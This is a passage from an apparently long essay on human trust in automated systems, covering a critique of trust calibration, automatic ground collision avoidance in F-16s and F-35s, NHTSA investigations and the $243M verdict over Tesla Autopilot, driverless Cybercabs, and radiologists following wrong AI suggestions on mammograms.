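Beltrão and colleagues intend the ranges as a first check and say they are not normative. A company might survey people before it has any data on how they use a system, and an unusually high score could prompt it to ask whether those people have understood the risks. This use is reasonable, provided the company does not treat a score of 3.0 as proof that there is no problem.

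For a more direct test, researchers could ask people to estimate how many payments in 10,000 would go to the wrong account, then compare the answers with test results. Separate questions about payments in poor light or by identical twins would also test functional and temporal specificity.

Even perfectly calibrated trust does not determine how much people should rely on a system, because that also depends on how much harm an error would do. As with the online shop's refunds, someone who knows a program's exact error rate may be right to accept its answers unchecked when mistakes do little harm, but wrong to do so when they do a lot.

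### Whether calibration is the right goal

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object to using trust calibration as a general goal for AI that helps people make decisions. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in the path in heavy fog, with a storm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The tool's recommendation was correct, so asking whether the hiker should have trusted it does not explain what went wrong.

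Benk and Sokol distinguish between small-world problems, where people know the options and their possible consequences, and large-world problems, where they do not, and perhaps cannot, know them. Choosing a card in a simple game is a small-world problem, while choosing a career is a large-world one. They argue that calibration rests on three assumptions that suit only small worlds: someone can establish whether the AI's answer was correct, the standard for judging it stays the same, and people already know their goals and options.

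Following the AI's advice is also only one way to deal with uncertainty. The hiker could wait for the fog to clear, turn back, or ask someone more experienced. Benk and Sokol therefore want AI to help people with more than the final choice. It could also help them work out their goals and options, and decide how to make the choice.

Lee and See's account can answer much of the objection raised by the hiking example. They define trust in terms of a person's goals, and this hiker presumably wanted to get home safely. If the hiker assumed that a tool for finding short paths would also find safe ones, the hiker's trust lacked functional specificity, and knowing the tool's purpose might have prevented the mistake. The example is therefore a better objection to experiments that only count how often people follow correct recommendations than to Lee and See's account.

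The objection is stronger when the AI changes what a person wants. Someone who asks an AI for career advice might start out wanting a high salary and finish the conversation wanting more free time. They could check what the AI said about salaries, but no later fact would settle whether it recommended the right career. It may then be impossible to calibrate trust in the recommendation, even if the person can still calibrate trust in some of the facts behind it.

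One reply to Benk and Sokol is that researchers only need a more precise definition, such as the one proposed by Guo and colleagues, which compares people's reliance with the best possible decisions. Benk and Sokol object that this works only when the problem is already well defined, including how much each outcome is worth. They accept that calibration is useful for such problems, and they do not claim that trust is irrelevant. They present no experimental evidence that their broader approach leads to better decisions, and they acknowledge that people may find it absurd to call a decision good if it ends with a head injury.

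The distinction between small and large worlds also applies to the choice of where to deploy an autonomous system. The hospital manager can measure how often the delivery robot gets stuck, but cannot list every situation it will encounter. Taking small steps, one of the strategies Benk and Sokol mention, suits this problem. The manager could start with one corridor at night and add others after seeing how the robot performs there, which would limit the harm if the first judgement about the robot was wrong.

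## Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground, steers it clear, and then returns control to the pilot. Pilots decide whether to rely on the system beforehand, by leaving it on or switching it off, because a pilot who has fainted cannot make that decision. Its designers therefore needed pilots to accept in advance that the system would occasionally override them.

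The system is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may have lost track of which way is up, concentrated too long on a target, or fainted from the forces in a tight turn. *Auto GCAS*, published by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the US Air Force and NASA, cites Air Force statistics that attribute 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes.

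### Taking control at the last moment

The system uses data on navigation and the aircraft's performance to predict its path, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot need not act, but can override the manoeuvre.

Lockheed Martin describes a student pilot in the Arizona Air National Guard who fainted during a high-speed manoeuvre. As the F-16 fell towards the ground, the system rolled it upright and began to pull up. The student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder.

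The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) reports that incapacitation lasts 12 seconds on average, and that pilots then need another 15 seconds to recover. An aircraft flying at 400 knots in a 30-degree dive descends about 340 feet per second, so it would lose more than 9,000 feet in those 27 seconds. Under the 2000 model, level 7, at which the machine acts without permission, is acceptable for time-critical decisions like this one.

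### Why warnings were not enough

Earlier systems mostly warned pilots and left the recovery to them. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains why this did not prevent enough crashes. An unconscious or disoriented pilot cannot respond properly, and an alert pilot may misunderstand the warning or make the wrong manoeuvre. Warning systems are also prone to false alarms, which reduce pilots' trust.

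False alarms are hard to avoid when the danger is rare. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of impending crashes and gives a false warning in one in 200 safe low-level manoeuvres. If one manoeuvre in 100,000 would otherwise end in a crash, a million manoeuvres would include ten real dangers. The system would give about ten correct warnings and 5,000 false ones, so only about one warning in 500 would be genuine.

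A pilot who made 2,000 of these manoeuvres a year would hear about ten false warnings annually but face a real danger only once in 50 years. Most pilots would therefore finish their careers without hearing a genuine warning. For half the warnings to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 200 to about one in 100,000.

Waiting longer before acting can reduce false alarms, because pilots often dive towards the ground intending to pull up. A computer may not be able to distinguish a deliberate dive from a fatal one with ten seconds left, but a pilot who meant to pull up would usually have done so by the time one second is left.

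An automatic system can act later than a warning system, because a warning must leave the pilot time to notice it and react. Suppose pilots consider any intervention premature if it comes more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground. If a pilot needs two seconds to respond, a warning early enough to help will always seem premature, but an automatic system can start the recovery within the last 1.5 seconds. Giving the machine more authority can therefore reduce false alarms.

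The designers called this interval the nuisance budget. To measure it, they had pilots fly towards terrain in different conditions and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.

Earlier work had defined nuisance by height above the ground, which is a poor guide to how much time remains before impact. An aircraft flying level at 500 feet over flat land may be in no danger, but one at that height in the 30-degree dive described above would hit the ground in about 1.5 seconds. Lyons and colleagues report that a single equation could approximate the acceptable timing for all aircraft. The recovery also had to be aggressive, using much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre.

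Because the system acts so late, it has little margin for errors in the map or in its estimate of the aircraft's position. According to *Air Force F-35s Are Getting Ground Collision Avoidance Tech 7 Years Early* (2019), versions from the 1990s had data problems, and engineers redesigned the system between 2003 and 2010.

### Why avoiding a crash came third

The system's designers ranked three rules: it must do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, must not impede the pilot, and must avoid collisions with the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

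The system's purpose ranks below two other rules. The first rule takes priority because a sudden pull-up could cause an accident, such as a collision with an aircraft flying above. The second does because pilots can switch the system off. An unnecessary recovery during an attack could spoil the mission, and a pilot who expected another would have a good reason to fly without the system.

Suppose one version of the system prevents 98 per cent of crashes when it is on, but unnecessary recoveries lead pilots to switch it off for a tenth of their flights. If the risk is the same on every flight, this version would prevent about 88 per cent of crashes overall. A version that prevents 90 per cent but that pilots never switch off would save more lives. The difference would be larger if pilots switched off the first version mainly for low-level missions, where they need it most.

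The override also gives pilots less reason to switch the system off, because they can cancel a single unnecessary recovery and keep the system's protection for the rest of the flight. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, quotes an F-16 test pilot who had experienced a few unnecessary recoveries, caused by other aircraft in formation or by steep dives and air combat manoeuvres. He said that pilots could easily cancel one when they recognised it.

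### What pilots thought of the system

Pilots put up "fierce resistance" to automatic ground collision avoidance despite its potential to save lives, according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation from ASASI, a society of air safety investigators. The presentation dates the start of the system's development to 1983 or earlier.

Lyons and colleagues surveyed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California online, then interviewed them for about 20 to 60 minutes each. The pilots' trust depended mainly on the system's ability to avoid false alarms. They became much more accepting of it once the designers had dealt with that concern.

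The pilots' trust also grew as they saw the system work reliably in tests. They liked the recovery manoeuvre because it matched their training. They also valued two arrow-shaped marks on their display, which move toward each other as a possible crash approaches and meet when the system is about to act. In Lee and See's terms, the tests gave the pilots evidence of the system's performance, and the marks showed them part of its process.

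The study explains why these pilots trusted the system but does not measure how closely their trust matched its reliability. Test pilots also know far more about a new system than most of its eventual users. Several members of the research team worked for organisations that had helped develop or test Auto GCAS, which is another reason to want evidence from ordinary squadrons.

For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. They concluded that pilots generally liked the system and trusted it appropriately. Its reliable performance, including lives saved, informed this trust, and pilots kept a healthy scepticism. Pilots also tended to blame faults on hardware rather than on the system's design. They may be right, but a broken sensor could still leave a pilot unprotected.

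Pilots reported that activations did not hurt their reputations, which surprised the researchers. If an automatic rescue made a pilot look incompetent, some pilots might prefer to fly without the system.

News of successful rescues may raise trust too. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* mentions press coverage of the first F-16 the system saved, over Syria, and says the researchers hoped for more articles like it. Such reports give pilots real evidence, but only of successes, and pilots would also need to know about failures and unnecessary recoveries to judge how much trust the system deserves.

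A larger survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots, *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019), connects these findings to the Technology Acceptance Model. Perceived usefulness was strongly related to use of the system, and perceived ease of use was moderately related to perceived usefulness. Since Auto GCAS works in the background, using it mostly means leaving it on.

There appears to be no published figure for how often pilots switch the system off. Lyons and colleagues mention that pilots can do this but do not report how many do. The evidence that pilots accept the system therefore comes mainly from what they say about it.

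### The danger of relying on it too much

Pilots could also misuse the system by flying more aggressively because they expect it to save them. The marks on the display might encourage this, since they show how close the aircraft is to an automatic recovery. Ho and colleagues found that the marks could change how pilots flew on operations.

Tucker Hamilton, who directed tests of the system on the F-35, warned against this in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights*. He told pilots not to use the system "as a crutch" and to fly as though it were not there. This advice conflicts somewhat with the purpose of the marks, which is to help pilots anticipate what the system will do.

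Some extra risk-taking would not cancel the benefit. If the system prevents 98 crashes in 100, pilots would have to get into 50 times as many dangerous situations to crash as often as they would without it. This assumes that the system works equally well in the new situations. Lyons and colleagues report that the system's designers assumed pilots would fly as they had before. The 98 per cent figure comes from historical accidents, and a pilot who deliberately flew at the system's limits could create situations that those accidents did not include.

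### Aircraft and crew saved

The Air Force began adding Auto GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that two F-16 pilots died in separate ground collisions in the last two months of that year, and that the system saved two others within four months of its introduction.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the Air Force's latest count, 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The laboratory's earlier *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020. In August 2026, Lockheed Martin's page claimed 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The page still described plans for 2019, so even this higher count may be out of date.

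These results are strong, especially when the pilot was unconscious and had no other way to survive. A save is less certain when the pilot was awake and might have pulled up in time. The counts also leave out unnecessary recoveries and any crashes the system failed to prevent, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

The Air Force also introduced Auto GCAS on the F-35 in 2019. The US Navy's Super Hornets already had a system that warns pilots of a possible collision with the ground, but The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) quotes the Navy as saying that automatic recovery could have prevented several fatal accidents over two decades. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the Navy would begin installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers, a related electronic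 warfare aircraft.

### Conditions that few other systems share

Auto GCAS shows that people can accept a highly autonomous system and, as far as the interviews indicate, use it appropriately. But its designers had unusual advantages, because the system has one narrow function and hitting the ground is almost always a failure. Few other decisions have such a clear criterion of success. For instance, a program that chooses a patient's treatment may have to weigh a longer life against severe side effects.

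The system's narrow function also made thorough testing possible. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes a 2010 project that performed more than 2,000 automatic recoveries, after which engineers made further changes to improve protection and reduce nuisance. If 2,000 independent tests under realistic conditions all succeeded, engineers could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below about one in 670. If they had to divide those tests equally among 100 tasks, twenty successes on each task would only support a failure rate below about 14 per cent with the same confidence. A system with many functions therefore needs far more testing to justify the same trust in each one.

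The choice between person and machine was also simpler because the pilot had too little time to respond. In the last second before a crash, an aircraft that is not recovered automatically is often not recovered at all. When a person has a few minutes to decide, however, a machine has to do better than that person to justify replacing them.

Auto GCAS also leaves pilots with nearly all of their usual work, so they keep practising their skills and following the flight. They regain control after a brief manoeuvre that has already removed the immediate danger. A system that takes over routine work can create the problems Bainbridge described even if it is as reliable as Auto GCAS.

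## Driver assistance and driverless cars

Auto GCAS leaves the flying to the pilot and takes control only at the last moment before a crash. Driver assistance, by contrast, steers, accelerates and brakes for long stretches, while the driver watches the road and has to take over when the system makes a mistake. The driver therefore has the monitoring job that Bainbridge thought people do badly, and may have only a few seconds to act.

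### Who drives and who watches

Engineers classify cars on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale from 0 to 5, which is based largely on what the person still has to do. This scale is separate from the ten levels of the 2000 model. As Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues explain in *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, a level 2 car controls its speed and steering together, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any time. At level 3, the driver may look away in certain conditions but must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car needs no driver under suitable conditions, such as within one city, and a level 5 car needs none anywhere.

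Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system. It combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that adjusts to the traffic ahead. Tesla also sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a more capable system that can drive on city streets. Despite its name, FSD is also level 2.

A person has to notice when something goes wrong in a level 2 car, but not in a level 4 one. These levels do not measure how well a car drives. A level 2 car might go a thousand miles without a mistake, while a level 4 shuttle might be able to drive only around a car park at walking pace.

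A level 2 car doesn't need the driver's approval for each action, so the driver isn't prompted to stop and think before it acts. Often the car's error is a failure to act, such as not slowing down for a stopped lorry. The driver then has to notice that the car hasn't started braking when it should have.

### Crashes that an attentive driver could have avoided

In August 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Teslas that had hit stopped emergency vehicles while on Autopilot. It closed the investigation in April 2024. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. Investigators set aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on or was unrelated to the crash, or they could not determine what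 happened.

The largest remaining group was 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of the 211, investigators had enough data to work out how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
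| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

Five seconds' warning is ample for a driver who is watching the road to stop before a stationary obstacle. A car at 62 mph covers about 139 metres in that time. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, the car stops in about 97 metres. With only two seconds' warning, the same driver would hit the obstacle at about 54 mph.

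NHTSA could identify the driver's response in 135 crashes. In 82 per cent of them, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. In one fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Tesla travelling at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. Investigators inspected the car and the site and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

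These figures do not show that most people who use Autopilot are inattentive. Suppose a system fails to respond to 1,000 hazards, and attentive drivers brake for 980 of them. The other 20 drivers are looking at their phones and crash. Every crash in the investigators' files would then involve an inattentive driver, although 98 per cent of drivers were paying attention. The files also cannot show whether the same people would have crashed more or less often without Autopilot.

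They are better evidence of how the crashes happened. The drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks, so those checks did not measure the attention that safe driving required. In another 55 crashes, drivers appeared to have accidentally switched off Autosteer by moving the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed but no longer followed the lane, and in 43 of these cases it crashed less than five seconds later. Like the officers of the Royal Majesty, these drivers may not have noticed that part of the automation had stopped.

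NHTSA compared Autopilot with other makers' level 2 systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier". Autopilot worked in a wide range of conditions but did little to keep drivers engaged. When drivers tried to adjust the steering, it resisted and then switched Autosteer off, which gave drivers who wanted to share the steering a reason not to. Other systems the agency tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves.

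### A recall by software update

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 of its US cars with Autopilot. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the company disagreed with the regulator's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. Tesla conceded in its filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

The remedy, a software update, made visual alerts more prominent and Autosteer simpler to switch on and off. It also added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could lose the use of Autosteer. IoT World Today, a technology news site, reports that this suspension comes after the system has switched itself off three or five times.

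NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 per cent, had received the update by January 2026. That is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it measures only installation. The update was meant to make drivers pay attention, so it has worked only if they behave differently.

The regulator had doubts about this from the start. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) describes a review of the recall that the agency opened on the day it closed its investigation. By then, it had identified 20 crashes involving updated cars, and Tesla had told it that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In preliminary tests with the driver-monitoring camera obscured, NHTSA could not identify a difference in when warnings began in updated and older cars.

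The 20 crashes are weaker evidence than the test. They happened within about four and a half months, or between four and five a month, compared with about 17 a month for crashes of the same types from August 2022 to the end of August 2023. This drop does not establish an improvement, because the later count was preliminary and the update took time to reach every car. Neither count gives a crash rate without the number of miles that people drove on Autopilot in each period.

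Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, was harsher, telling Transport Topics in *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy". The test with the obscured camera gives his view some support, although it covered only one part of the update. A Digital Trends timeline published in October 2026 lists the opening of the review but no result.

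### The Key Largo crash and the verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he suffered severe injuries.

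Tesla argued at trial that the driver was entirely at fault, but in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the company 33 per cent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The law firm WSHB called this the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

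Tesla asked the judge to throw out the $243 million verdict. Its lawyers said that mentions of Elon Musk, who runs the company, had misled the jury (Condon, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026).

The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The victims' side argues that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November 2026, Tesla again urged the court to vacate the verdict, blaming the driver's recklessness and denying any defect (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

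The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want the punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory damages, as Electrek reports in *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. On the figures above, that would reduce the total from about $243 million to about $170 million.

### Full Self-Driving in late 2026

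FSD handles more situations than Autopilot, so its driver has to intervene in fewer of them. This does not necessarily make the car safer, because the driver may also pay less attention. The table compares hypothetical versions of a car. As in the refund example, the number of uncaught mistakes is what matters, and here each one is a crash.

| Version | Mistakes per million miles | Share the driver catches | Crashes per million miles |
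|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10,000 | 99.9% | 10 |
| Improved | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Advanced | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Advanced, with no driver | 1 | None | 1 |

The improved version makes a hundredth as many mistakes as the early one but crashes twice as often. Its driver goes 10,000 miles between mistakes, about a year of ordinary driving, and has little reason to expect one on any given day. No study has established that attention falls this steeply. If drivers caught 95 per cent of its mistakes, the improved version would have only 5 crashes per million miles and would be safer than the early one. A company therefore needs to measure both how well each new version drives and how well drivers supervise it.

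NHTSA has two open investigations of FSD. One concerns glare, fog, dust and other conditions that reduce camera visibility. NHTSA upgraded that investigation in March 2026, and it covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. That July, NHTSA wrote to Tesla that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

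Telling drivers to be careful is not enough if they do not know when the car's sensors are failing. Suppose low sun blinds a car's cameras but not the driver, who is wearing sunglasses and can see the road well. The driver has no obvious reason to take over unless the car gives a warning.

The other investigation concerns reports that cars on FSD ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. It covered 62 complaints by December 2025 (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). Tesla says in its defence that it has repeatedly told drivers they must be ready to intervene. Regulators say many drivers in these accidents reported no warning before the car behaved erratically.

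Since 2024 Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera to check that drivers are watching the road. Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, this check does not activate in poor light, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Some owners have reportedly fooled the camera with plastic doll heads. Those owners like the system enough to bypass a check meant to protect them, so they would probably appear as satisfied customers in a survey of acceptance.

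On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, past cones and flares, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers inside. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Nobody has independently confirmed that the system was active, and the car's data may show otherwise.

In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three further deadly US crashes for which federal filings listed one of the two systems as engaged. Regulators redact parts of these filings, so outsiders can't easily judge what the system or the driver did. A system listed as engaged also did not necessarily cause the crash.

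### Three kinds of owner

Koskinen, Lyyra and colleagues studied how Tesla owners responded when Autopilot surprised them, and summarised the work on the LSE business blog. They analysed discussions on an online forum and sorted the drivers into three groups, all of which had experienced similar incidents.

Drivers in the "trust" group knew that Autopilot was imperfect but felt they had learned when it would go wrong, and they planned for those situations. The "low trust" group kept using it although they didn't feel they could predict it, and coped by staying alert, which they found stressful. The "no trust" group switched it off in certain situations or altogether, and some regretted buying it.

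The first group's confidence could be well calibrated, since these drivers distinguished between situations instead of trusting the car everywhere. It could also be misplaced, and the researchers did not compare the drivers' predictions with what their cars did. Tesla also changes the software often, so an owner who has learned that the car brakes late at a certain junction may find after an update that it no longer does, or that it now brakes late somewhere else.

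Koskinen and colleagues describe the third group's response as disuse. This fits Parasuraman and Riley's definition only if Autopilot would have helped these drivers. A driver who finds supervising the car more tiring than driving it may be making a sensible choice. Others may lose a benefit, such as help staying in lane on a long night drive, because one frightening incident at a junction led them to switch everything off.

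The researchers recommend better information and training, and clear notice of what each update changes, partly to increase trust among hesitant drivers. Lee and See would first ask whether those drivers trust the car too little, which the forum discussions cannot show. Because people choose whether to post, the discussions also cannot show how common each group is among owners.

### Drivers, makers and the question of abuse

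Forum users in the same study disagreed about whom to blame for these incidents. Some said the manual and warnings explain the system's limits well enough, so a driver who ignores them is responsible. Others blamed optimistic marketing, or argued that a system that works well most of the time leads people to trust it too much.

Business groups want the $243 million verdict against Tesla overturned in the Florida appeal. A manufacturers' association argues that the verdict would improperly punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless behaviour (Kang, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that it would expand the law by requiring manufacturers to adopt features that are not standard. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar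 Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026).

There is a strong case for blaming McGee in the Key Largo crash, because anyone who looks for a phone on the floor at 62 mph endangers other people, and he did not need to understand Autopilot to know that. But drivers learn from what happens when they look away. In an ordinary car, a driver who looks down for several seconds may drift over the line and be frightened, but with Autosteer on, usually nothing happens. A driver who glances at a phone five times on each of 400 trips a year gets 2,000 apparent confirmations that looking away is safe.

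A carmaker can foresee that drivers will misuse a driver assistance system, and it can change every car at once. NHTSA's comparison with other companies suggests that Tesla had practical alternatives. With stricter checks, drivers who find the alerts annoying may stop using the system or look for ways to cheat it. This risk doesn't justify a weak check, but it is a reason to test different checks on real drivers.

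The evidence about names is less direct. NHTSA wrote that "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control and may lead people to trust the system too much. Most other makers used words such as "assist". NHTSA's claim is plausible, but the agency did not measure the name's effect. Researchers could do so by describing the same car to different people under different names, asking them what it can do, and then observing how closely they watch the road. In a separate class action over its "self-driving" claims, Tesla argues that there is no proof all the buyers saw the statement at issue, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

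Tesla tells drivers to supervise Full Self-Driving constantly, but when someone asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using it, chief executive Elon Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state. Drivers are harder to blame for ignoring an instruction when the head of the company contradicts it.

Before the recall, Autopilot fit part of Parasuraman and Riley's definition of abuse. Tesla automated the steering and braking, left the driver to monitor them, and did too little to help the driver stay attentive. Unlike the supermarket employee with a dozen machines to watch, Tesla owners chose the technology and could switch it off, but the people it endangered outside the car could do neither.

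Describing the design as abuse does not excuse the driver. The Miami jury's verdict is consistent with this, because it rejected Tesla's claim that the driver was entirely to blame but did not assign most of the responsibility to the company.

### Taking the driver out

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000. A passenger can sleep in one without misusing it, because nobody expects the passenger to take over.

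Removing the driver therefore ends the problem of inattentive supervision, but it also loses the corrections an attentive driver would make. In the invented example above, taking the driver out of the advanced car doubles its crash rate, from 0.5 to 1 per million miles. The driverless car still crashes a tenth as often as the early version and a twentieth as often as the improved one. As with the online shop's refunds, greater autonomy need not mean more errors if the machine improves enough.

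Dong and colleagues wrote that early driverless taxis seemed satisfactorily safe in standard traffic, but they also described unexpected failures, some with casualties. In San Francisco, authorities licensed the taxis, then temporarily revoked the licences after residents objected strongly. The taxis there kept to certain areas and speeds, and people on board or working remotely intervened when necessary.

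Comparing the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers is fair only if both drive on similar roads, at similar times and in similar weather. A driverless taxi that stays on dry city streets might look safer than it is because it never drives on icy motorways, or less safe than it is because city streets have more junctions and pedestrians per mile.

The two groups also need the same definition of a crash. Tesla, for example, mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA found that only 18 per cent of police-reported crashes set off an airbag. If a company counted only airbag crashes for its own cars but all police-reported crashes for everyone else's, its cars would appear more than five times as safe even if they were just as dangerous. A taxi company's cars can instead appear more dangerous than they are if the company records every scraped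 bumper while ordinary drivers settle such damage privately.

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, but they are so rare that a small fleet's record is weak evidence of how often its cars will cause them. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and 1,000 driverless taxis each cover 50,000 miles a year. If the taxis are exactly as dangerous as human drivers, there is still about a 61 per cent chance that they will have no fatal crash in their first year. They would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash, which would take six years, before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that they were safer. By then the company would probably have replaced the software several times.

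Injuries provide evidence sooner than deaths do. If human drivers on the same roads injure someone once per million miles, a fleet that drives 50 million miles a year would have about 50 such crashes at the same rate. A count of 25 would be very unlikely to result from chance. It would not prove that the taxis cause fewer deaths, because they might avoid common minor collisions and still fail badly in an unusual situation.

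Driverless cars can also share a fault. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that in September 2026 someone petitioned the regulator to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The evidence was links to three videos, and the agency has so far agreed only to evaluate the allegation. If it is true, the cause may be software that every car in the fleet uses. Such a fault could lead to speeding at every school in the city and endanger more children than one speeding human driver would.

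Driverless cars that rely on remote human help still have some of the old supervision problem. Suppose one operator looks after 20 taxis, and each needs help once every two hours. The operator gets a request about every six minutes, each from a street they have not been watching, which is a form of the out-of-the-loop problem. This may be manageable on most days if the cars can stop and wait, but a power cut that knocks out the city's traffic lights could leave all 20 needing help at once.

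The Cybercab has no driver to judge each situation, so most of the decision to rely on it is made before it leaves the depot. Tesla certified that the car meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA opened an audit on the day the service began. The agency is examining the data behind the certification and how far Tesla relied on its view that some of the standards do not apply to a car without manual controls. Pedestrians share the road with the car whether or not they trust it. Passengers can decide whether to get in, but they have little way of checking what Tesla certified.

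## AI advice in medical diagnosis

Most medical AI leaves the diagnosis to a doctor. A program that marks a suspicious patch on an X-ray or names the most likely disease is at about level 4 of the 2000 model's scale, where the machine suggests an option and a person decides. Unlike the driver of a level 2 car, the doctor usually has minutes to think, and nothing happens until the doctor acts. Researchers can often establish the correct diagnosis, so they can count how often doctors follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

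### Following wrong advice

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues tested whether radiologists would follow wrong suggestions when reading mammograms (breast X-rays). According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product, making the first ten suggestions correct so that it would seem credible and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

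| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of their ratings wrong.

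According to the review, the comparison is strong because the same people read both kinds of image, but the figures should not be applied directly to practice. The radiologists were responding to invented advice that was wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases. The figures also compare only right suggestions with wrong ones, so they do not show how well the radiologists would have done without any.

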